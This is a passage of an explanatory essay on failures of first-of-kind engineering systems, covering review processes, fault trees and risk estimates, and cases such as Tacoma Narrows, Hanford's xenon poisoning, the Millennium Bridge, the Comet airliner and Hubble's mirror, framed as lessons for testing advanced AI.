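# Unforeseen failures in first-of-kind engineering systems, and what they teach about testing advanced AI

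## First-of-kind systems and the reviews they pass before use

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter passed its pre-launch reviews but failed at Mars on September 23, 1999. One organisation had written the flight software for metric units while another was entering thruster data in Imperial units, and this mismatch was enough to cause the loss without any part breaking. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, attribute the loss to weak oversight of work split between organisations.

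A first-of-kind system is one whose design, scale, technology or operating conditions lie outside operating experience. Its builders cannot look up how such systems usually fail, since few or none have run. Before the system is used, they have to find its failure modes, the particular ways in which a part or the whole can stop doing what it should, by calculation, review and testing. Some failure modes still appear only in use. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face a version of the same problem, because they test each new model before release but discover other failure modes from what it does afterwards.

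### What is new about a new system

A new design combines parts in an arrangement that nobody has run, even if every part is familiar. This matters because when subsystems share pipes, valves and feed lines, trouble in one can spread to another that the designers thought of as separate. Benjamin and colleagues cite Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in high-risk technologies, for this point. New scale means taking a satisfactory design past the sizes or loads for which anyone has data. Engineers also go beyond their experience when they trim a proven design. New technology brings defects that no earlier user could have found. And a familiar machine in new operating conditions may face stresses that vary far more than they did in its old job.

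Few systems are new in all of these respects. The builders of the Atlas rocket started from scratch, but the engineers of the Delta, first launched in 1960, started from an earlier rocket, the Thor, and replaced the components that had proved unreliable. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the Space Shuttle drew mostly on mature rocket technology, but its ceramic heat-protection tiles were new. Whoever approves a partly new design can use the record of the old parts as evidence, but still has to judge how far that record applies to the new use.

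### From requirements to first operation

A design review is a formal examination of a design by people who can approve, change or stop it. NASA (2023) prescribes a sequence of these reviews in its systems engineering requirements, with written success criteria for each. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the US Defense Acquisition University, gives much the same sequence for defence programmes.

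The system requirements review comes first. Reviewers compare the stated requirements with what the system is for, and they can catch a requirement that is missing, unclear or impossible to check. They also check that the system's interfaces are documented, including those with outside systems and those between its major elements.

At the preliminary design review, reviewers judge whether a design can, on paper, meet those requirements at acceptable risk and within the budget. By then, NASA expects a check that any inherited design suits its new job and a list of potential single point failures, meaning single elements whose failure would cause the loss of the mission's objectives, hardware or crew. The critical design review clears a project for full-scale fabrication. Before it, engineers must finish their tests of material properties and their analyses of loads, stress and fracture control,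 and they must justify accepting each single point failure that remains. A careful reviewer at this stage can find a bracket too weak for its calculated load, but will probably miss a load that nobody calculated.

Hardware tests provide another kind of evidence. In component qualification, engineers run a part under the conditions in its specification, and parts that cannot withstand them fail on the test bench. In integrated testing, they connect the parts, which can reveal connections that do not fit, software that misreads a sensor, or one unit interfering with another. Benjamin and colleagues point out that tests of single subsystems tend to miss complex interactions. Tests of the whole vehicle in flight conditions could reveal these interactions, but are too expensive to run often.

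NASA distinguishes the operational environment, where the product will work, from the "relevant environment", the subset of it needed to test the critical risks. Somebody has to choose that subset, and any condition they leave out stays untested, however well the tests go. NASA also separates verification, which is proof that a product complies with its requirements, from validation, which is proof that it serves its intended purpose. If the requirements were wrong, a system can meet them all and still do its job badly.

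Acceptance and readiness reviews follow. Reviewers check that engineers have resolved the failures and anomalies from earlier tests, that operators have their training and procedures, and that someone with authority has accepted the remaining risk. These reviews can catch unfinished work and unexplained test anomalies, but they add little new physical evidence about the system because the reviewers are mostly reading other people's results.

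Commissioning means running a finished system for the first time, in steps, up to its intended operating conditions. A power station can raise its output gradually and stop when a reading looks odd. A spacecraft cannot be started this gradually, and NASA's nearest counterpart is the post-launch assessment review, which a project must pass before routine operations. To pass, the observed performance must match the prediction, or engineers must understand the difference well enough to predict future behaviour with confidence. Because commissioning runs the whole system in its real surroundings, it can reveal failure modes that nobody had listed, but a fault in the finished machine can destroy expensive hardware.

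### Failure tables, fault trees and risk estimates

Reviewers at the two design reviews also examine safety analyses, and a small invented example is enough to explain the common ones. Suppose that a plant needs cooling water in an emergency. It has a main pump and an identical backup, and either can supply all the water. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that lists how each part can fail, what follows and how serious it is. For the two pumps it might look like this:

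| Part | Failure mode | What follows | How serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump | Does not start | The backup starts and supplies the water | Low while the backup works |
| Main pump | Starts, then stops | Flow dips until the backup takes over | Low while the backup works |
| Backup pump | Does not start | Nothing, unless the main pump has failed too | Low while the main pump works, but easy to overlook |
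| Backup pump | Starts, then stops | Nothing, unless the main pump has failed too | Low while the main pump works |

The analysts take one failure at a time, so every row looks tolerable. To see what happens when failures combine, they draw a fault tree. They start from one undesired state, the top event, here "no cooling water", and work backwards to the part failures that could produce it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* calls the method deductive for this reason. Logic gates join the events. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) teaches its students that the output of an OR gate occurs if any input occurs, and that of an AND gate only if all the inputs occur at the same time. In the example, a pump fails if it does not start OR if it stops early, and the plant loses its cooling water if the main pump fails AND the backup fails.

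Now put in some numbers. Let each pump fail to start on 0.006 of the occasions when the plant needs it, and stop early on another 0.004. The OR gate adds these, so each pump fails on 0.01 of demands. If the pumps fail independently of each other, the AND gate multiplies:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one demand in 10,000.

*An introduction to fault tree analysis* uses the term "minimal cut sets" for the smallest combinations of component failures that cause the top event. This tree has four, each pairing a failure of the main pump with a failure of the backup.

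The multiplication is only as good as the assumption of independence. Suppose both pumps take their electricity from one supply, which fails on 0.001 of demands. This is a common-cause failure: a single event disables several parts that the designers meant to back each other up. The supply needs no partner to stop the water, so it makes a fifth cut set on its own, and the sum becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011, or about one demand in 900.

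That is eleven times the earlier figure, though neither pump has changed. The power supply also affects whether a third identical pump is worth buying, because adding one lowers the probability only from 0.0011 to about 0.0010. If the analysts had left the power supply out of the tree, the third pump would have seemed to make the plant a hundred times safer.

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate the probability of an accident by listing scenarios and adding up their probabilities. If an emergency that needs the water arises once in ten years on average, the loss of cooling contributes 0.1 × 0.0011 = 0.00011 accidents a year. The analysts add this to the corresponding figures for pipe breaks, fires and the other scenarios on their list.

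The space and nuclear industries were both slow to adopt numerical estimates of risk. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged NASA from further quantitative work until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Until then, NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and other qualitative methods. The nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for safety after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

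All of these methods cover only the failure modes that somebody has listed. In the pump example, debris in a shared water intake might block both pumps on one demand in a hundred. If nobody thought of debris, neither the FMEA nor the fault tree includes it, and the calculated probability stays at 0.0011 when the true one is about 0.011. Better data on the pumps would not correct this error. In a guide for the team that analysed the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the NRC describes a fault tree as giving the probability that the system fails in one predefined state, computed from the events shown on the tree. Analysts can mark an event as "undeveloped" when they lack information about it or think its consequences insignificant, which shows later reviewers where the analysis stopped, but they cannot mark an event they never thought of.

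The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern, full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, estimated the probability that a reactor would not receive emergency cooling water. Benjamin and colleagues note that the estimate did not account for poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which they regard as the main reason the Three Mile Island accident went as far as a core melt.

Benjamin and colleagues consider these methods generally effective at finding component failures that combine and spread along the connections in the model. A competent fault-tree analyst would look for a shared power supply, for example. The methods are less effective at finding interactions that have little to do with the connections the designers intended, or accidents like the Mars orbiter's, in which every part may work as its makers meant it to. Other methods, such as system-theoretic process analysis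 (STPA), look for accidents like the orbiter's.

### Unknown and underappreciated risks

An unknown risk is one that nobody had identified when the system was approved. An underappreciated risk is one that somebody had identified but judged much smaller than it was. In the pump example, debris is an unknown risk if no analyst thought of it, and an underappreciated risk if an analyst entered it in the tree at one demand in a million. The calculated total would be wrong by nearly the same amount either way, but the remedies differ. The only remedy for an unknown risk is a wider search. An underappreciated risk has already been identified, so it needs a better measurement or a person in charge who takes it seriously.

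Benjamin and colleagues class the risks behind both Shuttle disasters as underappreciated. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets could fail at low temperatures. They also knew before the loss of Columbia in 2003 that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Earlier successes had made people overconfident about both risks, and nobody had adequately validated the models of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions.

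Benjamin and colleagues count the 2011 Fukushima accident as a known risk because a single accident of its type cannot show whether the risk estimate was too low or an extremely rare event happened. Some analysts would also call this risk underappreciated.

The maximum credible incident is the worst accident that designers consider possible, and it determines the size of the protective equipment. Engineers who think the worst case is one broken pipe will fit a relief valve large enough for one broken pipe. If an accident breaks three, the valve may open as designed and still be too small. Overlooking a failure mode can therefore also leave the system without adequate equipment to limit the damage.

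Margin is capacity or allowance beyond what the calculations require. It can cover an unidentified error, but only if the error uses up the same quantity. A thicker pipe wall, for example, helps against unexpected pressure but not against debris in the intake. NASA's reviewers look for margins of mass, power and memory at both the preliminary and the critical design review. Benjamin and colleagues found, however, that policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons encouraged probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but did not require any margin between the calculated accident probability and the permitted limit. In its annual report for 2014, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, warned that the actual risk of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially in early operation. It called for a healthy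 margin between the PRA figures and the minimum acceptable safety threshold. Benjamin and colleagues argue that leaving no margin means assuming that the unknown and underappreciated risks are small compared with the known ones.

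## Physical effects missing from the design model

Engineers simplify their calculations by dropping effects that seem too small to matter. They check the simplified model against structures or machines that already work, and if the predictions match, they use the model for the next design. This goes wrong when the next design is larger, lighter or more powerful in a way that makes a dropped effect grow faster than the effects in the model. The model still produces an answer, and years of good predictions give design reviewers little reason to question it.

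Suppose engineers size beams by calculating only the stress from the load, and limit that stress to half of what the material can bear. They ignore the beam's own weight, which uses 1% of the strength of the beams they have tested. They then scale the beam up in all three dimensions. Its weight grows with the cube of its length. If the load grows with the square, the stress from the load stays the same, but the stress from the beam's own weight grows in proportion to its length.

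| Size relative to the tested beam | Strength used by the load (calculated) | Strength used by the beam's weight (left out) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 51% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| 20 | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

At five times the original size, the engineers could still mistake the error for ordinary variation in the material. At fifty times, the error has used up a twofold safety margin, and the beam breaks under the load they designed it for. Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote widely on failure, pointed out in a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) that Galileo opened his *Two New Sciences* with the same problem, describing ships and obelisks that broke after their builders had scaled them up from smaller, successful ones.

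### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had the third longest suspended span in the world when it opened in July 1940. It collapsed on November 7 in a 42-mile-an-hour wind (Petroski, *American Scientist*, 2004). Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a light and slender deck. Sean Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* compares the bridge with the George Washington Bridge of 1931. The Tacoma span was 72 times as long as its deck was wide, more than twice the earlier bridge's ratio, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington.

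Designers of the time treated wind as a static load, a steady sideways push. By that standard the 42-mile-an-hour wind on November 7 was mild, exerting only about 4.5 pounds per square foot on a surface facing it. The investigators concluded that Moisseiff had followed accepted practice. But a static analysis assumes that the deck stays still, and at Tacoma the deck's movement changed the forces on it.

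Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, its deck began to twist, one edge rising as the other fell. A twisted deck meets the wind at an angle, and large vortices form above and below it. If the resulting pressure pushes the deck in the direction it is already turning, the wind adds energy with every swing. A heavy, stiff bridge loses more energy to friction than it gains from the wind, so the twisting dies out. The Tacoma deck gained more energy than it lost, so the swings grew, which engineers call torsional flutter.

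Generations of physics students learned instead that the cause was resonance, which occurs when an outside force repeats at close to a structure's natural frequency, as when someone pushes a swing in time with its motion. Under resonance, the movement should peak at a particular wind speed and shrink above it. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* cites Bernard Feldman, who found no such peak in the twisting motion, and a 1991 analysis by Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan, who argued that the amplification keeps rising with wind speed. A designer can cure a resonance by shifting the bridge's natural frequency, but flutter keeps getting worse as the wind strengthens unless the deck is stiffer, heavier or differently shaped.

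The federal inquiry had called resonance "improbable", according to the American Physical Society. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, was testing models of the bridge in a wind tunnel and saw the twisting in his early models before he saw it on the bridge. His tests came too late to influence the design. A wind-tunnel model can reveal an effect that the designers left out of their equations, because real air flows around it.

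### Hanford B Reactor, 1944

At Hanford, also in Washington State, the missing effect was nuclear. DuPont started building B Reactor, the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium, in October 1943. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on September 26, 1944, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*. Its designers could draw on Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago and a pilot plant in Tennessee. But they intended B Reactor to produce 250 million watts, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *B Reactor* puts at more than a million times the power of the Chicago reactor.

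Each time a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. To keep the power steady, one of these, on average, must split another nucleus, so anything else that absorbs neutrons threatens the chain reaction. Xenon-135 absorbs them thousands of times more readily than uranium does, and the reactor makes it in the following way:

1. About 6 in every 100 fissions lead to iodine-135.
2. Iodine-135 turns into xenon-135 with a half-life of 6.6 hours, meaning that half of it changes in that time.
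3. Each xenon-135 nucleus then either decays, with a half-life of 9.1 hours, or captures a neutron. Both events turn it into something that absorbs few neutrons, but the capture costs the reactor a neutron.

At low power, neutrons are so sparse that nearly all the xenon decays before it can capture one. Let r be the rate of capture divided by the rate of decay, so that r rises in proportion to the density of neutrons. Once the xenon has reached a steady level, and counting the little that fission produces directly, the loss is about

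6.5 × r / (1 + r) neutrons per 100 fissions.

When a xenon nucleus is as likely to capture a neutron as to decay (r = 1), the reactor loses about 3.3 neutrons to xenon per 100 fissions. At a thousandth of that power it loses about 0.0065, too few to notice. A model that leaves out xenon can therefore match a small reactor almost perfectly.

At Hanford, the operators raised the power, but over the following hours it fell until the chain reaction stopped. With fission stopped, the reactor made no new iodine. The iodine already in the fuel kept turning into xenon, but as the iodine ran out, the xenon decayed faster than it formed. Eventually so little xenon was left that the reactor could start again, and then xenon built up and stopped it once more.

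In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up*, George Bankoff explains that the designers calculated a minimum of about 1,500 fuel channels from the measured neutron absorption of every material they put into the reactor. The calculation left out xenon-135, which forms only during operation. DuPont built 2,004 channels, according to the physicist Alvin Weinberg's reply (2004) to the letter. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious, but the extra channels held enough fuel to overcome the xenon's neutron absorption. Operators discharged the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944.

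Accounts differ on which engineer deserves credit for the margin. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, who led the design, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* names George Graves, who had insisted on having "stuff to spare". The margin suited the problem because the extra fuel supplied neutrons to replace those the xenon absorbed.

### The Millennium Bridge, 2000

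London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge over the Thames, opened on June 10, 2000. With up to 2,000 people on it at a time, it swayed sideways so much that many held on to the balustrades, and its owners closed it two days later. Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the engineering firm that designed the bridge, describe what followed in *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, published in Ingenia.

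Footbridge designers routinely allowed for the downward force of footsteps. People also push sideways as they walk, left with one foot and right with the other, but with only about a tenth of the force. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers had assumed these sideways pushes would have a negligible effect if people walked out of step. The Millennium Bridge was lighter and more flexible sideways than most bridges.

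Arup's engineers had people walk on moving platforms in two university laboratories, and in July 2000 they put 100 people on the bridge itself for the first of several crowd tests. They measured the bridge's motion and worked out the force from it. The average sideways force from one walker came out as

F = K × V,

where V is the sideways velocity of the bridge and K is a constant. This force acts in the direction of the motion, so walkers add energy to the sway much as the wind added energy to the twisting at Tacoma. Damping, the friction that makes a vibration die away, is also proportional to velocity but acts against the motion. Each walker therefore cancels a fixed amount of the bridge's damping. If the bridge starts with damping c and each walker cancels k, then N walkers leave c − Nk, and the sway grows once N exceeds the critical number c/k.

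Science News' *Why the wiggle in a crowd's walk can put a wobble* reported that the critical number of walkers in the tests was around 165. Belykh and colleagues use a damping of about 29,250 newton-seconds per metre in their simulations, so a threshold of 165 implies that each walker cancels about 177 newton-seconds per metre. With 100 walkers, 40% of the damping remains and a chance sway soon dies out. With 170, none remains and the sway grows until people can no longer walk normally. A trial with 100 people might therefore have found nothing wrong. According to Petroski, 150 people had danced on the new Solférino footbridge in Paris the year before to test for this sort of weakness, but it still swayed on its opening day.

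Arup considered stiffening the bridge to raise its lowest sideways frequency from 0.49 to about 1.3 cycles per second, beyond the range that walkers were thought to excite. Roughly tripling the frequency would have required at least nine times the stiffness. The engineers added damping instead, mainly with 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers. The bridge reopened in February 2002.

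Later research suggests that a bridge can start to sway without people walking in step. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith had thought that a chance sway made people fall into step with the bridge, which strengthened the sway and brought more people into step. But *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* cited measurements on other bridges that showed little sign of synchronised walking when the swaying began. Belykh and colleagues reviewed reports from about 30 bridges, and the most definitive study they found estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the motion. They also simulated three models of walking. In one, the walkers could not synchronise, and the bridge still became unstable at the critical number. In the other two, people fell into step only after the sway had begun.

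Belykh and colleagues attribute the extra energy to the way people keep their balance. If two people put a foot down at the same moment with their legs leaning in opposite directions, their sideways pushes cancel. If the bridge then moves left, one leg leans more and pushes harder, while the other becomes more upright and pushes less. On average, the difference acts in the direction the bridge is moving. The size of this effect depends on where people place their feet on a moving surface, and experimental evidence on that is limited. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that synchronisation is unnecessary than that this explanation is complete.

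Arup's explanation was probably wrong, but the dampers worked because the engineers had sized them from the measured relation between force and velocity, which holds whatever makes people push. A designer who trusted the explanation could have made the mistake of only keeping a bridge's frequency away from the rate of walking. On Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge, a crowd set off two sideways vibrations at once, and neither matched the average walking frequency.

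### A pattern in bridge failures

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They drew attention to a few bridges of well-established types that had failed although their designers had followed accepted methods. Brady and Petroski give the main causes:

| Year | Bridge | What the designers missed or underrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Iron ties meant to add strength also compressed and bent the cast-iron beams, which buckled sideways |
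| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | The wind that night may have been about five times as strong as the designer had assumed |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Members under compression buckled during construction |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | The moving deck drew energy from the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Slight errors of shape and stresses left by welding made steel plates buckle |

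Sibly and Walker argued that in the early bridges of each type, some factor was of secondary importance to strength or stability but became decisive as the bridges grew. By then, engineers had forgotten why the design method worked and what its limits were. The history of suspension bridges fits this account well. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier failures and used trusses and diagonal stays to keep the deck steady in wind. These features worked so well that designers in the 1900s hardly considered such failures possible, and over the following decades they left the trusses and stays out.

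The dates in the table are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker called this spacing a point for discussion rather than a serious observation, but suggested that 30 years might be long enough for engineers to lose touch with what the previous generation knew. Petroski extended the idea in 1993, naming the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers, as the type most likely to suffer a major failure around 2000. Engineers had first intended the design for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by then spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and the cables on several bridges had begun to vibrate unexpectedly.

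Petroski had predicted that a cable-stayed bridge would fail around 2000, but when he reviewed the prediction in 2004, no completed one had failed catastrophically. He counted the swaying footbridges in London and Paris as the predicted failure and expected the next around 2030. This preserved the pattern only by loosening its criteria, since neither footbridge was cable-stayed and neither fell down. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Discover suggested that it was the predicted failure, seven years late. According to Brady, Petroski excluded it because the cause was undersized connecting plates and not a new type of behaviour.

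The 30-year interval is poor evidence for when the next bridge failure will come. Five dates give only four intervals, and there were many accidents to choose from. Such even spacing would be very unlikely to arise by chance if someone had chosen the five bridges without looking at the dates. But suppose that only 20 of the 143 accidents were prominent enough to qualify, and that they fell at random over the 123 years from 1847 to 1970. The chance of finding at least one within two years of any given date is then about 56%, and the chance of finding one near each of four dates, 30, 60, 90 and 120 years after the start, is about 10%. A person looking for a cycle could also try other intervals and starting points. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists at least a dozen failures in the 1950s alone, halfway between two dates of the supposed cycle.

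The mechanism that Sibly and Walker described is better supported, because engineers can check it in each case without relying on the dates of failures. Still, a handful of famous bridges cannot show how often it operates. Estimating that would require counting the designs that engineers pushed beyond experience without disaster, such as the cable-stayed bridge, where they noticed the vibrations and fitted dampers. Scheer's book on bridge failures, reviewed by Happy Pontist (2010) in *Failed Bridges*, offers some wider support. Scheer found hardly any failure that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Designers had never considered some possibilities, or had acted in ways that looked grossly rash afterwards.

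### Epistemic accidents and Aloha Airlines Flight 243

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. He defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technological assumption proves wrong, even though people had good reasons to hold it beforehand. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on April 28, 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

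Boeing had designed the fuselage so that it could tear safely. Metal straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square, and a growing crack was supposed to turn at a strap so that one panel flapped open and released the pressure. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. They drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin tore as planned. To test for metal fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its design life, and found no major cracks.

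Unlike the test section, the aircraft on Flight 243 was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air, and poor bonding had let salt water seep between its aluminium sheets. Corrosion forced the sheets apart and put stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks grew from many rivet holes along the same line. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. On Flight 243, many small cracks joined almost at once into one longer than 40 inches, and the straps could not stop it.

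Downer argues that engineers cannot test every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault, so they must judge which conditions matter, and they base that judgement on the same theory the test is supposed to check. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to correct their theories. He also expects them to recur, unlike the chance combinations of small faults that Charles Perrow described, because every machine of the same design shares the mistaken assumption. After a Comet airliner crashed into the sea in 1954, investigators could not find the cause, and a second Comet failed in the same way within four months. But engineers can learn a great deal from such accidents. Downer credits much of the reliability of modern airliners to manufacturers who change their designs slowly and so retain the lessons of earlier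 crashes.

The main objection to calling these failures unforeseeable is that evidence was often available. Wind had been destroying suspension bridges since 1818, and shortly before the Tacoma collapse it had caused dangerous oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge. A crowd had set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975, and engineers had published studies of swaying footbridges by the early 1990s. Downer replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Hindsight does make them easier to pick out, but Roebling recognised the danger of wind in advance by reading about bridges that had already fallen.

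Much of the disagreement is about whose knowledge to judge a designer by. Moisseiff's assumption was reasonable by the standards of his colleagues in the 1930s, but not by what engineers had known eighty years earlier. Downer may also be right that engineers will always have good reasons for some mistaken beliefs, even if somebody could have prevented each accident.

Tacoma Narrows is a poor example of an epistemic accident because its designers had lost knowledge that the profession once had, and a review of old failures, or wind-tunnel tests done earlier, could have recovered it. The Millennium Bridge is a closer fit. Reports of sideways swaying existed, but Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith found none that quantified the force, so even a designer who had read them all could not have calculated a safe number of walkers. Flight 243 is also a partial fit, because the industry knew that some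 early 737s had flaws that cracked the skin, but not that the cracks could join up so suddenly. Boeing could have tested a corroded, badly bonded section if someone had thought the combination important.

Hanford fits Downer's idea best, although the reactor survived. Physicists could have suspected that a fission product would absorb neutrons, but no earlier reactor had run at high enough power for xenon-135 to be a serious problem, so searching old records would not have helped DuPont's engineers. They needed spare capacity and a start-up in which the reactor could fail without destroying itself.

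## Tests that do not reproduce service conditions

A test can reveal an effect that designers left out of their calculations, as the wind-tunnel models of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did. It can do so only if it includes the conditions that produce the effect and engineers measure the result correctly.

Suppose a company tests the backup pump from the earlier cooling-water example. It might test a pump with better bearings than those in the pumps it sells, so the specimen outlasts the product. It might set the pump's flow with a faulty gauge and then check the flow with the same gauge, so the reading would always match the target. Or it might run the pump for ten minutes when an emergency lasts ten hours, and never see the motor overheat. The pump passes each test, and reviewers then have less reason to look at it again. The de Havilland Comet was tested with an unrepresentative specimen, the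 Hubble Space Telescope was checked with a faulty measuring instrument, and a test of Boeing's Starliner capsule stopped too early.

### The de Havilland Comet, 1954

The British-built Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. Its cabin pressure exceeded the outside pressure by about 8.25 pounds per square inch, a difference roughly 50% larger than usual. Each flight stretched the aluminium skin and let it relax again. Repeated loads can cause fatigue, in which a crack grows even though each load is far too small to break the metal.

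De Havilland's engineers knew they were going beyond existing experience. The Air Registration Board required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent deformation, but the company tested to twice the working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), both the company and the Board believed a cabin that survived double pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. The engineers built a 26-foot section of the front cabin and loaded it about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and another 2,000 times to slightly more than the working pressure.

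By 1953 aircraft engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins. De Havilland applied the working pressure to the same test section about 16,000 more times, for a total of about 18,000 loadings, before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin seemed ample.

On January 10, 1954, a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, and all 35 people on board died. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely. It considered fatigue too, but mainly in the wings, because cracks had appeared in the wing of a prototype under test and the load on a cabin changes much less often. De Havilland's designers had wrongly concluded from the fatigue test that the cabin was safe, and after the accident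 they still believed that the test's 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about it. Flights resumed on March 23. On April 8 a second Comet, which had made only 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water. They raised and lowered the cabin pressure with water instead of air, because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. This aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of another 1,830, or 3,060 in all. The crack began at the corner of a window. The tank did not reproduce vibration from the engines and the air, so one investigator suggested that 3,060 flights in the test might correspond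 to about 2,500 in service.

Strain gauges then showed why the windows were vulnerable. The investigators estimated a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of a window corner under working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but as an average over two or three inches of skin. The company objected that its test section had survived double the working pressure, which by the investigators' estimate would have meant a stress of 86,000, about 30% more than the metal's breaking strength. The court's technical advisers replied that aluminium is ductile, so an overstressed spot stretches and passes some of its load to the metal around it.

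That stretching also made the test section a poor guide to other Comets. As a rough illustration, assume that the metal at the window corner stretches permanently once it reaches 50,000 pounds per square inch, and that the stress then rises no further. At double pressure the corner reaches 50,000 instead of 86,000. When the engineers release the pressure, the stress falls by the full 86,000, to −36,000. The minus sign means that the surrounding skin now squeezes the stretched spot. On later flights it goes through a different range of stress from a corner that nobody has overloaded:

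| Window corner | Stress on the ground | Stress in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Never overloaded | 0 | 43,000 |
| Overloaded once to double pressure | −36,000 | 7,000 |

The stress changes by 43,000 on every flight in both rows, but in the overloaded corner the metal is in compression for most of that change, which tends to hold cracks closed. The real figures would have been different, but an overload like this generally lengthens fatigue life. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the test section's 16,000 further cycles largely to the earlier overload, which had cold-worked the metal at the window corners (stretched it and so changed its properties). No Comet that carried passengers had gone through the double-pressure test.

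Ordinary variation between cabins is a less likely explanation. Nominally identical structures can differ in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine when the stress is high. The cabin that failed near Elba had lasted 1,290 flights, the one near Naples 900, and the one in the tank 3,060, a range of about 3.4 to 1. The test section lasted 20 times as long as the Naples cabin. It also had fewer windows than a real cabin, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end near the critical windows. The court's advisers could not tell whether the bulkhead had made the section stronger or weaker.

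The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, Mr Tye, was not fully convinced that fatigue had caused the crashes. He argued that if a typical cabin lasted 3,000 flights, two were unlikely to fail at around 1,000. But a single tank test could not show what was typical, and Tye could suggest no other cause. Investigators had also found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window in the Elba wreckage. The evidence for fatigue in the Naples aircraft is weaker because little of the wreckage could be recovered, and the case depends mainly on the similarity of the two accidents.

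In 1956 the British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete pressure cabin that had not been used for strength tests. This removed both the overload and the artificial bulkheads, but the manufacturer had to give up a whole cabin for the test.

### The Hubble Space Telescope, 1990

Engineers tested the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror with a faulty instrument. NASA launched Hubble on April 24, 1990, and announced two months later that it would not focus properly. In *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), NASA's investigating board traced the fault to the 2.4-metre main mirror, which the contractor Perkin-Elmer had finished polishing in 1981.

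Opticians can easily test a mirror whose surface is part of a sphere, but Hubble needed a slightly different curve. Perkin-Elmer therefore used a null corrector, a device that makes a mirror of the correct non-spherical shape look spherical in the test. It worked in this way:

1. Light passed through the corrector, an arrangement of two small mirrors and a lens, which gave the light waves the shape that the finished mirror was supposed to have.
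2. The light struck the large mirror and returned through the corrector.
3. An interferometer, an instrument that compares light waves, combined the returning light with a reference beam. A mirror that matched the corrector gave a pattern of straight stripes, and one that did not match gave bent stripes.
4. The opticians polished the places where the mirror did not match, and tested it again.

They repeated this until the mirror matched the corrector almost perfectly. But the procedure could only make the mirror as accurate as the corrector. The corrector's parts had to be within 0.01 millimetres of their correct spacing, and its lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place.

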